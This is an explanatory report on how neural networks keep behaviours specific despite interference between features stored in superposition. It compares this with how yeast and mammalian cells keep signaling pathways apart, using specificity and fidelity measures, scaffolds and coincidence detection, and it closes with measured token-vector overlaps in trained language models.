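# How neural networks keep behaviors specific despite interference between features

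## What is feature interference, and why is specific behavior surprising?

A neural network is a program made of long chains of simple arithmetic. Its constants, called weights, are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. At each step, the network computes a list of numbers, called activations, that depend on the input. Researchers can read recognizable information from these activations, such as whether a text is in French or a picture contains a dog. A property that the network represents internally in this way is called a feature. Networks seem to represent far more features than they have activations to hold them, so features share the same activations. As a result, a part of the network that reads one feature also picks up traces of others, which are called interference.

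Language models mostly produce output that fits the context, which is surprising because interference should cause errors. For example, a mention of Paris could activate the feature for French text and make the model switch from English to French in its answer.

### Activations and the residual stream

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel whose contents at any point are the sum of the token's initial encoding and everything the earlier layers have added. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. Feed-forward layers pass each token's stream separately through a bank of units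 called neurons. Both kinds of layer read the stream by taking weighted sums of its numbers and write to it by adding new numbers. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer subtracts it.

The stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it and reading from it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones, but a single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the layers above. The ratio is higher in deeper models such as GPT-3, a large model from 2020 with 96 layers.

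### Features as directions

A list of m numbers is also an arrow in a space of m dimensions. The usual working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in that space, and that the activations are a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here h is the activation vector, fᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its feature direction. A feature's value may depend on the input in a complicated way; only the step from feature values to activations is linear. An early hint of this structure came from word encodings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Some quantities in trained models don't fit the assumption because they follow curves or spread over several dimensions, but much interpretability research relies on it.

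Researchers have to estimate a trained model's directions, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a much longer list of directions while using only a few of them at a time. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released such tools for Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The longest lists hold about a million directions, and the training targets range from 10 to 150 active directions per token. Because the researchers chose these targets in advance, the targets don't show how many features the model uses per token. The researchers call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from whatever features the model actually uses.

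### Superposition, and what it is not

A network with no more features than dimensions can give each feature a direction at right angles to all the others, so that no feature interferes with another. This is geometrically impossible when there are more features than dimensions. Networks seem to store more recoverable features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

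*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) credits Arora and colleagues (2018) with first discussing the idea for modern deep learning and Olah and colleagues (2020) with turning it into a hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave it its present form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They built networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network had to compress a list of artificial features into a smaller hidden layer and then reconstruct the list. Each feature was either zero or a random value between 0 and 1. The reconstruction ended with a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

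How the networks stored features depended on sparsity, the condition that only a few features are active on any one input. Given five features, two hidden dimensions and no sparsity, a network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, it kept more of them, in directions that were no longer all at right angles. Five equally important features, each active 5 percent of the time, formed a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, the same network never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were. The toy models show that ordinary training can produce superposition, and that both sparsity and a nonlinear step matter for it. They are much weaker evidence about large models, and the paper itself calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

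*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest current survey of the work that followed. It adopts the definition of superposition from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026). A set of features is in superposition if every feature's direction overlaps that of at least one other feature in the set, and if a single decoder can recover all their values while leaving at most a fraction ε of each feature's variance unexplained. A set with fewer features than dimensions could meet both conditions, so showing that a network holds more features than dimensions also requires counting the features.

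The definition concerns directions, not neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This doesn't necessarily indicate superposition, though people often assume it does. If two features each have their own neuron and we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so a readout along either one recovers its feature perfectly, without interference. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which neurons became polysemantic because of chance in the initialization, even though the networks had enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

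### Signal, cross-talk and the overlap bound

To use a feature, a later layer has to get its value back out of h. The simplest readout is a weighted sum. Choose a readout direction vᵢ and take its inner product with h, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Since h is itself a sum of feature directions, the answer splits in two:

vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σⱼ(vᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ, with the sum running over every j other than i.

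The term before the sum is the signal, and the sum is interference, or cross-talk. The inner product of two vectors of length one is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the readout for "is in French" has an inner product of 0.2 with the direction for "mentions Paris". On an English sentence about Paris, the true value for French is 0 and the value for Paris is 1, so the readout gives 0.2. Through the network's weights, such overlaps also create effective connections between unrelated features. Researchers call these connections interference weights.

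How small can the overlaps be? Take d directions of length one in m dimensions, with d larger than m. However one arranges them, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs of different directions, come to at least

d(d − m)/m.

The bound follows from the d-by-d table of all the overlaps. Each direction's overlap with itself is 1, so the diagonal sums to d. Because the directions occupy only m dimensions, the table has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, which also sum to d. The squared entries have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. That sum is smallest when m eigenvalues each equal d/m, which makes it d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves a minimum of d(d − m)/m for the overlaps between different directions. The regular pentagon, with five directions in two dimensions, meets this bound at 7.5.

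The bound rules out zero interference, but it does not force any one pair of directions to interfere badly, because the interference can be spread over all the pairs. When the number of directions d is much larger than the number of dimensions m, the average squared overlap need only be about 1/m. For example, a million directions in ten thousand dimensions can have a typical overlap of about 0.01. The number of directions that can fit while keeping every pairwise overlap below a fixed small value grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

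The bound also does not show that a network must do its task badly. Shi and colleagues state that it limits neither the loss on a downstream task nor the error of a nonlinear decoder. The bound counts all pairs of features equally, although a pair matters only on inputs where at least one of its features is active. Overlap can even help when features tend to occur together. For example, Prieto and colleagues found that "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas".

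Suppose d features are stored in m dimensions, with the strong assumption that they all vary independently and by the same amount. Reading each feature along its own direction then gives a total squared error of at least d(d − m)/m times the variance of one feature. Better readout directions can reduce this factor to d − m, and no linear readout can go lower. For a million features in ten thousand dimensions, even the best linear readout loses 99 percent of the total variance. A network that keeps its features usable at this ratio must be exploiting sparsity, a nonlinear readout, or regularities in which features appear together, all of which this calculation leaves out.

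### Two codes small enough to check by hand

The smallest example puts two features in one dimension. Let f₁ and f₂ each be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently, and store them as

h = f₁ − f₂.

The two directions are exact opposites, which is the worst overlap possible, but a ReLU readout still does well. It estimates f₁ as the positive part of h and f₂ as the positive part of −h. If neither feature is active, both readouts are 0, and if only one is active, its readout is 1 and the other is 0. The code fails only on co-activation, when both features are active on the same input, because h is then 0 and so are both readouts. This happens with probability p². At p = 0.01, that is one input in ten thousand, and the readout explains about 99 percent of each feature's variance.

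A linear readout cannot do this. It can only rescale h, and half of the variance of h comes from each of f₁ and f₂. The best linear readout therefore recovers exactly half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. Someone who tests a network only with linear probes could conclude that a feature is missing or badly stored when a ReLU in the next layer would read it almost perfectly.

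Sharing also gives a lower expected squared error than storing only f₁ and always guessing 0 for f₂, as long as p is below one half. The error is 2p² with sharing and p when only f₁ is stored. At p = 0.01, sharing makes the error fifty times smaller.

The next case has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, so every pair has an inner product of −1/2. If one feature is active with strength t, the three readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU removes the negative values, so recovery is exact at any strength. If two are active at strength t, each reads as t/2 and the third is negative, so the network would still identify the right features but at half their true strength. If all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and h is zero, just as it is when nothing is active, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

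Both codes depend on their cross-talk being negative, so that a ReLU can remove it. Larger codes also have positive cross-talk, and removing it requires a threshold, which weakens the real signal too.

### Why specific behavior is a puzzle

Both small codes work when one feature is active at a time, but language models have many active at once. If the sparse autoencoders are even roughly right, each token has tens or hundreds of active features, and their cross-talk adds up. With k active features, each of strength at most 1, and overlaps of at most μ, the false signal on any readout can reach kμ. For a hundred features and overlaps of 0.01, the false signal can reach 1, which is as large as the signal from a fully active feature.

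That is the worst case, in which every overlap pushes the same way. If the signs are random, most of the cross-talk cancels and a typical readout is off by about 0.1. But a model with a million features has a million readouts. If the errors followed a bell curve, about 1,350 inactive features would show a false value above 0.3 on every token, compared with a hundred features that are actually active. These figures are illustrative, and trained networks are not random. Still, small average interference is not enough to explain specific behavior, because each wrong feature could push the output in the wrong direction.

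Multilingual models illustrate what specific behavior requires. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese and estimated their features with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. In the 12-layer models, features in the early layers were mostly language-specific, those in the middle layers responded to several languages alike, and those in the last layers were more language-specific again. A model completing a sentence about the four seasons therefore uses largely the same internal parts in French as in German. A small set of features in the last layers helps determine the output language, and by intervening on these features the researchers could suppress one language and substitute another.

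A model can use the same features for several languages without interference, but doing so makes it rely heavily on a few signals. Information about the language enters in the early layers and late-layer features use it, so it has to pass through the middle layers in the same residual stream as all the other information about the sentence. The models did worse in languages other than English, which Harrasse and colleagues attribute partly to weak late-layer features.

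Depth makes the problem harder because each layer computes new features from readouts that already contain errors, then writes the results back for later layers to read. Hänni and colleagues worked out theoretically how a network could compute with true-or-false features in superposition, and found that stacking such layers could make the error grow exponentially. Even an error that grew by only a tenth per layer would be about nine thousand times larger after 96 layers. Their remedy was to follow each working layer with an extra layer that only cleans up small errors, but language models aren't deliberately built with such layers.

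## How do cells keep signals apart when their pathways share parts?

Living cells face a similar problem. A cell detects a signal at its surface, such as a hormone or a rise in salt, and relays it inward through a chain of proteins until the right genes switch on. Many of these chains share proteins, so a signal that enters one chain can leak into another. Cell biologists call this leakage crosstalk. They have defined exact measures of it, proved what simple pathways cannot do, and studied mutants to see what happens when a protection fails. No published work seems to have made the full comparison between cells and neural networks, so the parallels with networks are this report's own.

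### Three responses from one set of kinases

Many of the proteins in these chains are kinases. A kinase attaches a phosphate group to another protein, which often switches that protein on. Enzymes called phosphatases remove the phosphate. In a mitogen-activated protein kinase (MAPK) cascade, one kinase activates a second, the second activates a third, and the third acts on proteins that control genes.

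Baker's yeast controls three responses through signaling pathways that share parts. Pheromone from the opposite mating type makes a cell prepare to mate. Nutrient shortage makes it grow in filaments. Osmotic stress, caused by a high concentration of salt or other dissolved substances outside the cell, makes it produce glycerol to balance the pressure.

| Signal | First kinase | Second kinase | Third kinase | Response |
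|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mating pheromone | Ste11 | Ste7 | Fus3 and Kss1 | Mating |
| Nutrient shortage | Ste11 | Ste7 | Kss1 | Filamentous growth |
| Osmotic stress | Ste11 | Pbs2 | Hog1 | Glycerol production |

The stress and mating pathways also share proteins that act before Ste11. Patterson, Goupil and Thorner (2021), in *Cdc42-Specific GTPase-Activating Protein Rga1 Squelches Crosstalk*, list four proteins that help activate both Hog1 and Fus3: Cdc42, Ste20, Ste50 and Ste11 itself. Yet of these two, osmotic stress normally activates only Hog1, and pheromone activates only Fus3. The stress pathway has two branches, and only the one that starts from the sensor Sho1 uses the shared proteins and can leak into the mating pathway. The other starts from the sensor Sln1 and bypasses Ste11.

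The separation is good but imperfect. Osmotic stress also briefly activates Kss1, as Tatebayashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2020) point out in *Osmostress enhances activating phosphorylation of Hog1 MAP kinase by mono‐phosphorylated Pbs2 MAP2K*.

Signaling pathways in mammalian cells also share parts. In PC12 cells, a rat cell line, two growth factors act through the same MAPK cascade. Epidermal growth factor (EGF) makes the cells multiply, and nerve growth factor (NGF) makes them sprout projections like those of neurons.

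### Output specificity and input fidelity

"Keeping signals apart" can mean two things. Lee Bardwell, a cell biologist, recalls in *Molecular Systems Biology at 20* (Bheda, Hou and colleagues, 2025) that a project to model one protective mechanism stalled because the group first had to define signaling specificity. *Ultrasensitive Responses and Specificity in Cell Signaling* (Haney, Bardwell and Nie, 2010) uses the group's two-part 2005 definition as the basis for its analysis.

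Take two pathways, X and Y, each with its own signal and its own output. Write X|Y for the amount of X output when only Y's signal is present. Output specificity asks which output a given signal drives harder:

S_X = (X|X) / (Y|X) and S_Y = (Y|Y) / (X|Y).

Input fidelity asks which signal a given output responds to more strongly:

F_X = (X|X) / (X|Y) and F_Y = (Y|Y) / (Y|X).

A pathway can have an S above 1 and an F below 1. Suppose X's signal produces 10 units of X output and 4 of Y output, while Y's signal produces 2 units of X output and 3 of Y output. Each signal produces more of its own output than of the other, so S_X is 2.5 and S_Y is 1.5. But X's signal produces more Y output than Y's own signal does, so F_Y is only 0.75. A yeast cell with this fault would turn on its mating genes more strongly in salty water than near a mate.

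A network has mutual specificity when both S values are above 1, and mutual fidelity when both F values are above 1. Haney and colleagues score a network by the smallest of these four ratios, so a score above 1 means the network has both properties.

Specificity compares amounts of two different proteins, which may take effect at very different concentrations, so its value depends on the scale chosen for each. One natural choice is to divide each output by its level under its own signal, which makes S_X equal F_Y and S_Y equal F_X. In the example, this lowers S_X from 2.5 to 0.75, so the apparent specificity depended on the units. Fidelity doesn't have this weakness. It compares the same output under different signals, and changing the scale doesn't affect the result.

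### Two limits on a single shared component

In the simplest shared network, both signals activate one common component, and that component activates both outputs. Let x be the active amount of the common component. If each output forms at a rate proportional to x and decays at a rate proportional to its own amount, it settles where formation and decay balance. The X output is then ax and the Y output is bx, for some constants a and b. Whatever x is, the ratios come to

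S_X = a/b and S_Y = b/a.

The product of S_X and S_Y is 1, so they cannot both exceed 1. Strengthening the connection to X raises S_X and lowers S_Y by the same factor. Fidelity has the same problem. If X's signal sets the common component to x₁ and Y's signal sets it to x₂, then F_X = x₁/x₂ and F_Y = x₂/x₁, so their product is also 1.

Straight-line responses are a fair description only of weak signals, which activate a small part of each protein pool. Stronger signals saturate the response. Haney and colleagues describe this with a Hill function,

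response = xⁿ / (xⁿ + Kⁿ),

where K is the level of x that gives half the maximum response and the Hill exponent n sets the steepness. With n = 1, x must rise 81-fold to take the response from 10 to 90 percent of its maximum. With n = 2 it must rise ninefold, and with n = 4 only threefold. Biologists call responses with n above 1 ultrasensitive, or switch-like. Such a response largely ignores levels of x well below K and reacts strongly once x passes K. Steepness can arise when several molecules must bind together, or when a protein needs several phosphates before it works.

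Curved responses make mutual specificity possible because two curves that start at zero can cross again above it, unlike two straight lines. Suppose the X output is 10x/(x + 100) and the Y output is x/(x + 1). If Y's signal sets x to 1, the Y output is 0.5 and the X output is about 0.1. If X's signal sets x to 1,000, the X output is about 9.1 and the Y output is about 1. So S_Y is about 5 and S_X is about 9 without any added protection, but F_Y is only 0.5.

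No choice of increasing curves can fix this. Suppose both outputs rise whenever x rises. The two signals must set x to different levels, since otherwise both fidelities would be exactly 1. The signal that sets x higher then produces more of both outputs, so the other pathway's output responds more to the wrong signal than to its own, and its fidelity is below 1.

Fidelity is therefore harder to get than specificity. Mutual specificity only requires two response curves that cross. For mutual fidelity, the network must violate one of the proof's assumptions: that the outputs only rise with x, that x is their only input, that both outputs depend on the same pool of x, and that the system is at steady state. The insulating mechanisms found in cells can each be understood as violating one of these assumptions.

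### Cross-pathway inhibition

One pathway's output can suppress the other's. Haney and colleagues model this by dividing the rate at which Y output forms by 1 + (X output)/G, where G is the amount of X output that halves the rate.

In yeast, the protein Tec1 turns on the genes for filamentous growth. During mating, Fus3 attaches phosphates to Tec1 that mark it for destruction, which keeps those genes quiet even though pheromone has activated the kinases upstream of them. Deleting Fus3 made a reporter gene for the filamentation pathway eight times as active, according to *Stable Pseudohyphal Growth in Budding Yeast* (2015). In a survey of phosphate sites across the yeast cell, *R2‐P2 rapid‐robotic phosphoproteomics enables multidimensional cell signaling studies* (2019) reports phosphates on both of Tec1's destruction sites at every time point after pheromone. Both sites also had phosphates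 ten minutes after the researchers limited glucose, so the mark is not unique to mating.

If the responses are linear, this kind of inhibition cannot produce mutual fidelity at any strength. The Y output becomes proportional to x/(1 + cx), where c measures the strength of the inhibition. This flattens as x grows but never falls, so the proof still applies. Inhibition can produce mutual fidelity when the Y output saturates at a low level of x and the X output turns on only at a higher level. As x increases, the Y output then rises, levels off, and falls as the X output suppresses it. Inhibition can reduce the Y output by a factor of at most 1 + c, where c is now the largest possible X output divided by G, and the score stays below that factor.

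The drawback is that the two responses can't run at full strength together. This may be acceptable for mating and filamentous growth, but yeast separates mating from stress differently. Patterson and colleagues report that Hog1 does not shut down any particular stage of the mating pathway, and cells exposed to pheromone and osmotic stress together turned on both sets of genes.

### Coincidence detection

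An output can also require two things at once: the shared component and a second input that only the right signal supplies. Biologists call this combinatorial signaling. In the model, the X output has its full value under X's signal, but under Y's signal it is multiplied by a leak k between 0 and 1. With straight-line responses,

S_X = a/b and S_Y = (b/a)(1/k).

The product is now 1/k instead of 1, so both can exceed 1, but the smaller can be at most √(1/k). The same holds for the two fidelities. A leak of 1 percent therefore limits the smaller one to 10. The square root appears because the second input protects only the X output, and the benefit has to be spread over both pathways. Curved responses raise the limit to 1/k, which is 100 for the same leak.

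Tatebayashi and colleagues found a coincidence detector of this kind in the stress pathway. Pheromone activates Ste11, which can act on Pbs2, the protein that activates Hog1. But Pbs2 has two sites that need a phosphate, and Ste11 fills only one of them. With one site filled, Pbs2 can activate Hog1 only if osmotic stress also acts directly on that step, so pheromone alone does not activate Hog1. In yeast that lacked the known stress sensors but had a permanently active Ste11, adding salt still activated Hog1, which showed that stress also acts at a second point, further down the pathway.

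They then gave Hog1 two mutations that make it easy for Pbs2 to activate even without stress. Pheromone activated Hog1 in these cells but not in otherwise identical cells with normal Hog1. Removing the need for a second input therefore let the pheromone signal reach Hog1, which is strong evidence that this need normally blocks it. How stress changes the Pbs2–Hog1 step is still unknown.

Fus3 is similarly protected because Ste7 activates it poorly unless pheromone has also engaged the protein Ste5. Kss1 does not need Ste5, which helps explain why signals from osmotic stress can leak into Kss1 but not Fus3.

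### Scaffolds and compartments

Ste5 is a scaffold, a protein that binds several members of one cascade, in this case Ste11, Ste7 and Fus3. When pheromone arrives, Ste5 moves to the cell membrane, where Ste20 can activate the Ste11 it carries. *How scaffolds shape MAPK signaling* (Witzel, Maddison and Blüthgen, 2012) describes how Ste5 raises the local concentration of the kinases, places their activity in one part of the cell, and changes Fus3 so that Ste7 can activate it.

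Haney and colleagues model only the separation. The shared component exists in two pools, one on the scaffold and one loose in the cell, and each pathway uses one pool. The same equations also describe two compartments, such as the nucleus and the fluid around it. Molecules move between the pools at rate D and become inactive at rate r.

Suppose only X's signal is present, and let H be the active amount in X's pool and A the amount in the other. The second pool gains DH from exchange and loses (D + r)A, so at steady state

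H/A = (D + r)/D = 1 + r/D.

When the connections and signals are equally strong, all four ratios equal 1 + r/D, which is also the best possible score with linear responses. If the exchange rate is one ninth of the deactivation rate, r/D is 9 and the score is 10.

A switch-like response can enlarge this difference. Let c = r/D, give both outputs the same Hill function with K = 1, and let u be the level that a signal would produce in its own pool if there were no exchange (the paper calls it a). The score is then

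(1 + c)ⁿ · [(2 + c)ⁿ + uⁿ] / [(2 + c)ⁿ + uⁿ(1 + c)ⁿ].

For c = 9, n = 2 and u = 2, this is 100 × 125/521, or about 24. The active amount is 1.82 in the right pool, above the half-maximum level of 1, and 0.18 in the wrong pool, below that level. The right output therefore reaches 77 percent of its maximum and the wrong one about 3 percent.

Changing n or the signal strength shows where the gain comes from. With n = 1, the same settings score only about 4, worse than the straight-line case, because the stronger signal saturates its output and no threshold suppresses the weaker one. With n = 2 and a signal one tenth as strong, the score rises to about 97, close to the ceiling of 100, but the correct output reaches only 3 percent of its maximum.

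The model also implies that a scaffold must hold an active kinase for longer than the kinase stays active, since otherwise r/D is small. Tatebayashi and colleagues doubt that scaffolds do this, because kinase activity can last several minutes or more and scaffold complexes typically fall apart sooner. This doubt led them to look for another mechanism.

Pincet (2007), in *Membrane Recruitment of Scaffold Proteins Drives Specific Signaling*, also questions the usual picture. Using typical binding strengths and protein numbers, Pincet calculated that on average 19 Ste5 molecules in a cell carry a given kinase, but only 0.19 carry two kinases at once. On these numbers, Ste5 can't be where the whole cascade runs, contrary to other accounts. Pincet argues that moving single kinases to the membrane is enough to make signaling specific. In the model, a cell without Ste5 at the membrane has almost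 70 active Kss1 molecules and fewer than 2 active Fus3 molecules. With Ste5 there, it has 600 active Kss1 and 2,600 active Fus3 molecules.

Pincet treats this as a specific response, and by the measure of output specificity it is. Fus3 outnumbers Kss1 by about 4 to 1 during mating, and Kss1 outnumbers Fus3 by at least 35 to 1 otherwise. But Kss1 is supposed to serve filamentous growth, and the model has nearly nine times as much active Kss1 during mating as without it, so its fidelity is only about 0.12. If the numbers are roughly right, the scaffold insulates Kss1 badly and something downstream has to correct for it. One candidate is the destruction of Tec1. Another is the location of Kss1, since *Nuclear relocation of Kss1 contributes to the specificity of the mating response* (2017) reports that Kss1 is normally in the nucleus and moves out when the mating pathway switches on.

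Too many scaffolds can also weaken a signal, because when scaffolds far outnumber kinases, most carry an incomplete set of kinases. Witzel and colleagues cite experiments in which yeast were engineered to make increasing amounts of Ste5. Their response to pheromone first strengthened, then weakened.

### Separation in time

The impossibility proof compares settled levels, so it does not cover pathways that carry information in the timing of a signal. *Multiplexing oscillatory biochemical signals* (de Ronde and ten Wolde, 2013) defines kinetic insulation as an arrangement in which different signals use the common pathway at different times. In a related arrangement, the signals differ in duration. In the rat cells, EGF briefly activates ERK, the last kinase of the cascade, while NGF produces sustained activity. An output that builds up slowly will respond to NGF but respond little to the brief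 burst from EGF. The reverse is also possible if the output responds to a change and then resets while the new level persists.

Yeast may use timing to separate stress signals from mating signals. Patterson and colleagues found that when osmotic stress does leak into the mating pathway, it takes much longer to turn on the mating genes than the stress genes. The protein Rga1 switches off the Cdc42 that the stress has activated. The researchers suggest that this normally ends the shared signal before the slower, mistaken response starts, and they describe this as a type of "kinetic proofreading".

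### What switch-like responses add

Haney and colleagues reduce the strength of each steady-state mechanism to a single number, c, and derive the best score it allows.

| Mechanism | Strength c | Best score, straight-line responses | Best score, Hill responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-pathway inhibition | Largest X output ÷ amount that halves Y's formation | 1 | Below 1 + c |
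| Combinatorial signaling | 1 ÷ leak | √c | Below c |
| Scaffold or compartments | Deactivation rate ÷ exchange rate | 1 + c | About (1 + c)ⁿ |

The values of c are not on a common scale, so the table doesn't show that a scaffold is a cell's best option, but we can compare how the scores grow. With inhibition or combinatorial signaling, the bound grows in proportion to c no matter how steep the responses are. When the pools are separate, the steepness becomes an exponent, so modest separation and a modest switch together give a large score.

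The difference comes from where each output's threshold can lie. Ideally, it is above the level of x that the wrong signal produces and below the level the right signal produces. When both outputs respond to the same pool, the X threshold needs x₂ < K < x₁ and the Y threshold needs x₁ < K < x₂. These conditions contradict each other, so only one pathway can benefit from a steeper response, and the other mechanism has to protect the other pathway. With two pools, each threshold has its own pair of levels to lie between. Haney and colleagues checked this by simulating 10,000 random settings for each mechanism. Making only one response steeper gave scaffolds no advantage over the other mechanisms, while making both steeper raised their scores rapidly.

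Switches are therefore most useful after something else has made the right signal larger than the wrong one. A threshold can widen a tenfold difference between two signals, but it can't make the smaller signal the larger one.

### What happens when yeast loses its insulation

All these bounds come from models with two pathways and a few reactions. Experiments with mutants show that real yeast cells depend on active protection. In cells without Hog1 or Pbs2, osmotic stress activates Fus3 and Kss1. Blocking Hog1's kinase activity with a drug has the same effect, so the protection requires that activity, not just the presence of the protein.

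Patterson and colleagues then looked for other genes that keep the stress signal out of the mating pathway. They built a strain with spare copies of the Hog1 and Pbs2 genes, so that a single mutation could not easily disable either, and put a gene that the cells needed for growth under the control of a mating promoter. They grew the cells under osmotic stress without pheromone, so only a cell whose stress signal leaked into the mating pathway could form a colony. Of 16 independent mutants, 10 had mutations in the gene for Rga1, and all 10 mutations removed the part of the protein that switches off Cdc42.

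When the researchers put one of these damaged genes into fresh cells, osmotic stress turned on a mating reporter, but only if the cells also had the sensor Sho1. The leak therefore went through the shared route rather than reflecting a general loss of control over the cells' responses. Deleting Rga1 had a milder effect than damaging it. A related protein, Rga2, seems to partly compensate for its loss, and deleting both reproduced the stronger leak. Extra Rga1 suppressed the leak far more than it suppressed the normal response to pheromone.

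Leaks of this kind can harm cells. Cells that lack both Rga1 and Hog1 grow poorly even without osmotic stress, and Patterson and colleagues attribute this to the mating pathway, which stops cell division in preparation for mating. But some leakage is normal and may do no harm, and Bardwell now thinks much of the crosstalk biologists observe is useful or tolerable. The review *HOG Signaling* (2026) describes the Sho1 branch of the stress pathway as activating Kss1 and the Sln1 branch as limiting it. When only the Sho1 branch is working, osmotic stress turns on mating-related genes through Kss1.

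### Two signals at once

Output specificity and input fidelity describe how a network handles one signal at a time. Cells often receive several signals at once, and a network that has both properties might still fail to keep those signals apart.

de Ronde, Tostevin and ten Wolde (2010), in *Multiplexing biochemical signals*, asked whether one protein could carry two signals simultaneously. Each signal is either low or high, which makes four combinations, and the only thing the outputs can read is the amount of a shared protein, V. Each output must reveal whether its own signal is high, whatever the other is doing. V therefore needs four distinguishable levels, and the order of the levels turns out to matter. The order that works is

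neither signal < second signal alone < both signals < first signal alone.

A cell could produce this order if each signal alone turned on the gene for V and the two together partly blocked it. The first output is simple to produce from V because it only has to come on in the upper half of V's range. The second has to be high at the two middle levels of V and low at both ends, so it must rise and then fall as V increases. In the model, this happens because V activates both outputs and the first output represses the second. The first output must also respond gradually rather than switch fully on, because when both signals are present it has to be high enough to register but too low to shut off the second output.

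With about 500 molecules each of V and the outputs, the model transmits the full 2 bits, enough to answer two yes-or-no questions, despite random fluctuations in the number of molecules. With fewer than about 50 molecules of V, it can't keep the four levels apart. These results are calculated, and the researchers proposed testing them in experiments with synthetic gene networks.

The later model by de Ronde and ten Wolde combines a constant signal with an oscillating one. One output averages V over time, so it tracks the constant signal. The other adapts to any steady level and responds to the size of the oscillations. Each channel can carry more than 2 bits. Some crosstalk remains even without random noise, because the response to the oscillations depends partly on the average level they are added to.

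### Applying the measures to the antipodal pair

The code h = f₁ − f₂ stores two features in opposite (antipodal) directions. Like the simplest shared network, it has two inputs, one common quantity and two outputs. When only one feature is active, the other's readout is 0, so all four specificity and fidelity ratios are 1 divided by 0, or unlimited. A cell with a single shared component and no insulating mechanism could not achieve this.

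The proof doesn't apply to the code because it assumes that both outputs increase with the shared quantity, and the code's second readout falls as h rises. The assumption is natural for a cell, because concentrations can't be negative and a chain of activating kinases produces more output when it receives more input. A cell therefore needs an extra component, such as an inhibitor, to make an output fall as its input rises, while a neural network needs only a negative weight.

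The pair still fails when both signals are active at once, which the two measures do not test. Two on-or-off signals need four distinguishable levels, but h has only three, so by the standard of de Ronde and colleagues the pair does not multiplex two signals.

The shared state of a real network is a vector with many dimensions. Vectors have no single order from low to high, so the first step of the proof (one signal must set the higher level) no longer applies. Suppose two feature directions have length one and an overlap of 0.2, and each feature is read along its own direction. When one feature is active, its readout is 1 and the other is 0.2, so all four ratios are 5. The readouts that give these ratios are linear, and nothing inhibits, gates or separates the signals.

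A good pairwise score guarantees much less in a network than in a cell with two or three pathways. If every overlap were 0.01, each feature would score 100 against any other single feature, but the score leaves out the cross-talk that builds up when many features are active together.

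## How much interference is there in trained models?

The overlaps in the earlier examples, such as 0.01 and 0.2, are only illustrations. Researchers have measured overlaps in trained models, but an overlap between two directions does not prove that one feature disturbs the other, or that any disturbance reaches the output.

Suppose the directions for "mentions Paris" and "is in French" overlap. A researcher can show this by computing their inner product. Showing that the overlap creates a working connection also requires knowing which directions the next layer responds to, and how often and how strongly the features are active. Showing that the connection changes behavior requires removing it and comparing the model's outputs with and without it. Overlap is by far the easiest of these to measure, because it requires no data and no experiments on the running model.

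Similarity between feature directions is also a poor substitute for measuring whether features are active on the same tokens or affect each other. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two features can have similar directions without doing either. Low similarity can also be misleading, because two features that each overlap little with a third can together activate it.

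### Overlaps measured in language models

Overlap is easiest to measure in the output head, the last step of a language model. The output head has one direction for every token in the vocabulary, and it scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of that token's direction with the final activations. These directions are rows of a weight matrix, so nobody has to estimate them.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) treated tokens as features and compared every pair of token vectors in models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model had a vocabulary of about fifty thousand tokens or more and far fewer dimensions, yet no token's vector had zero length, so the models represented every token. The average squared overlap between vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the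 number of dimensions, which gives a typical overlap of about 0.03 at a thousand dimensions. The data were noisy enough that the researchers did not fit a line to them.

Random directions also give an average of 1/m, so a value of 1/m doesn't show that training spreads the directions out well, even though it is close to the lowest average that the overlap bound allows. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial features, calculates that for networks of practical width, even the best possible arrangement would barely improve on random directions. It takes a billion features in about 2,000 dimensions as a reasonable baseline for Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. Two random directions in that space typically overlap by 0.02, but each direction overlaps its closest neighbor among the billion by about 0.14.

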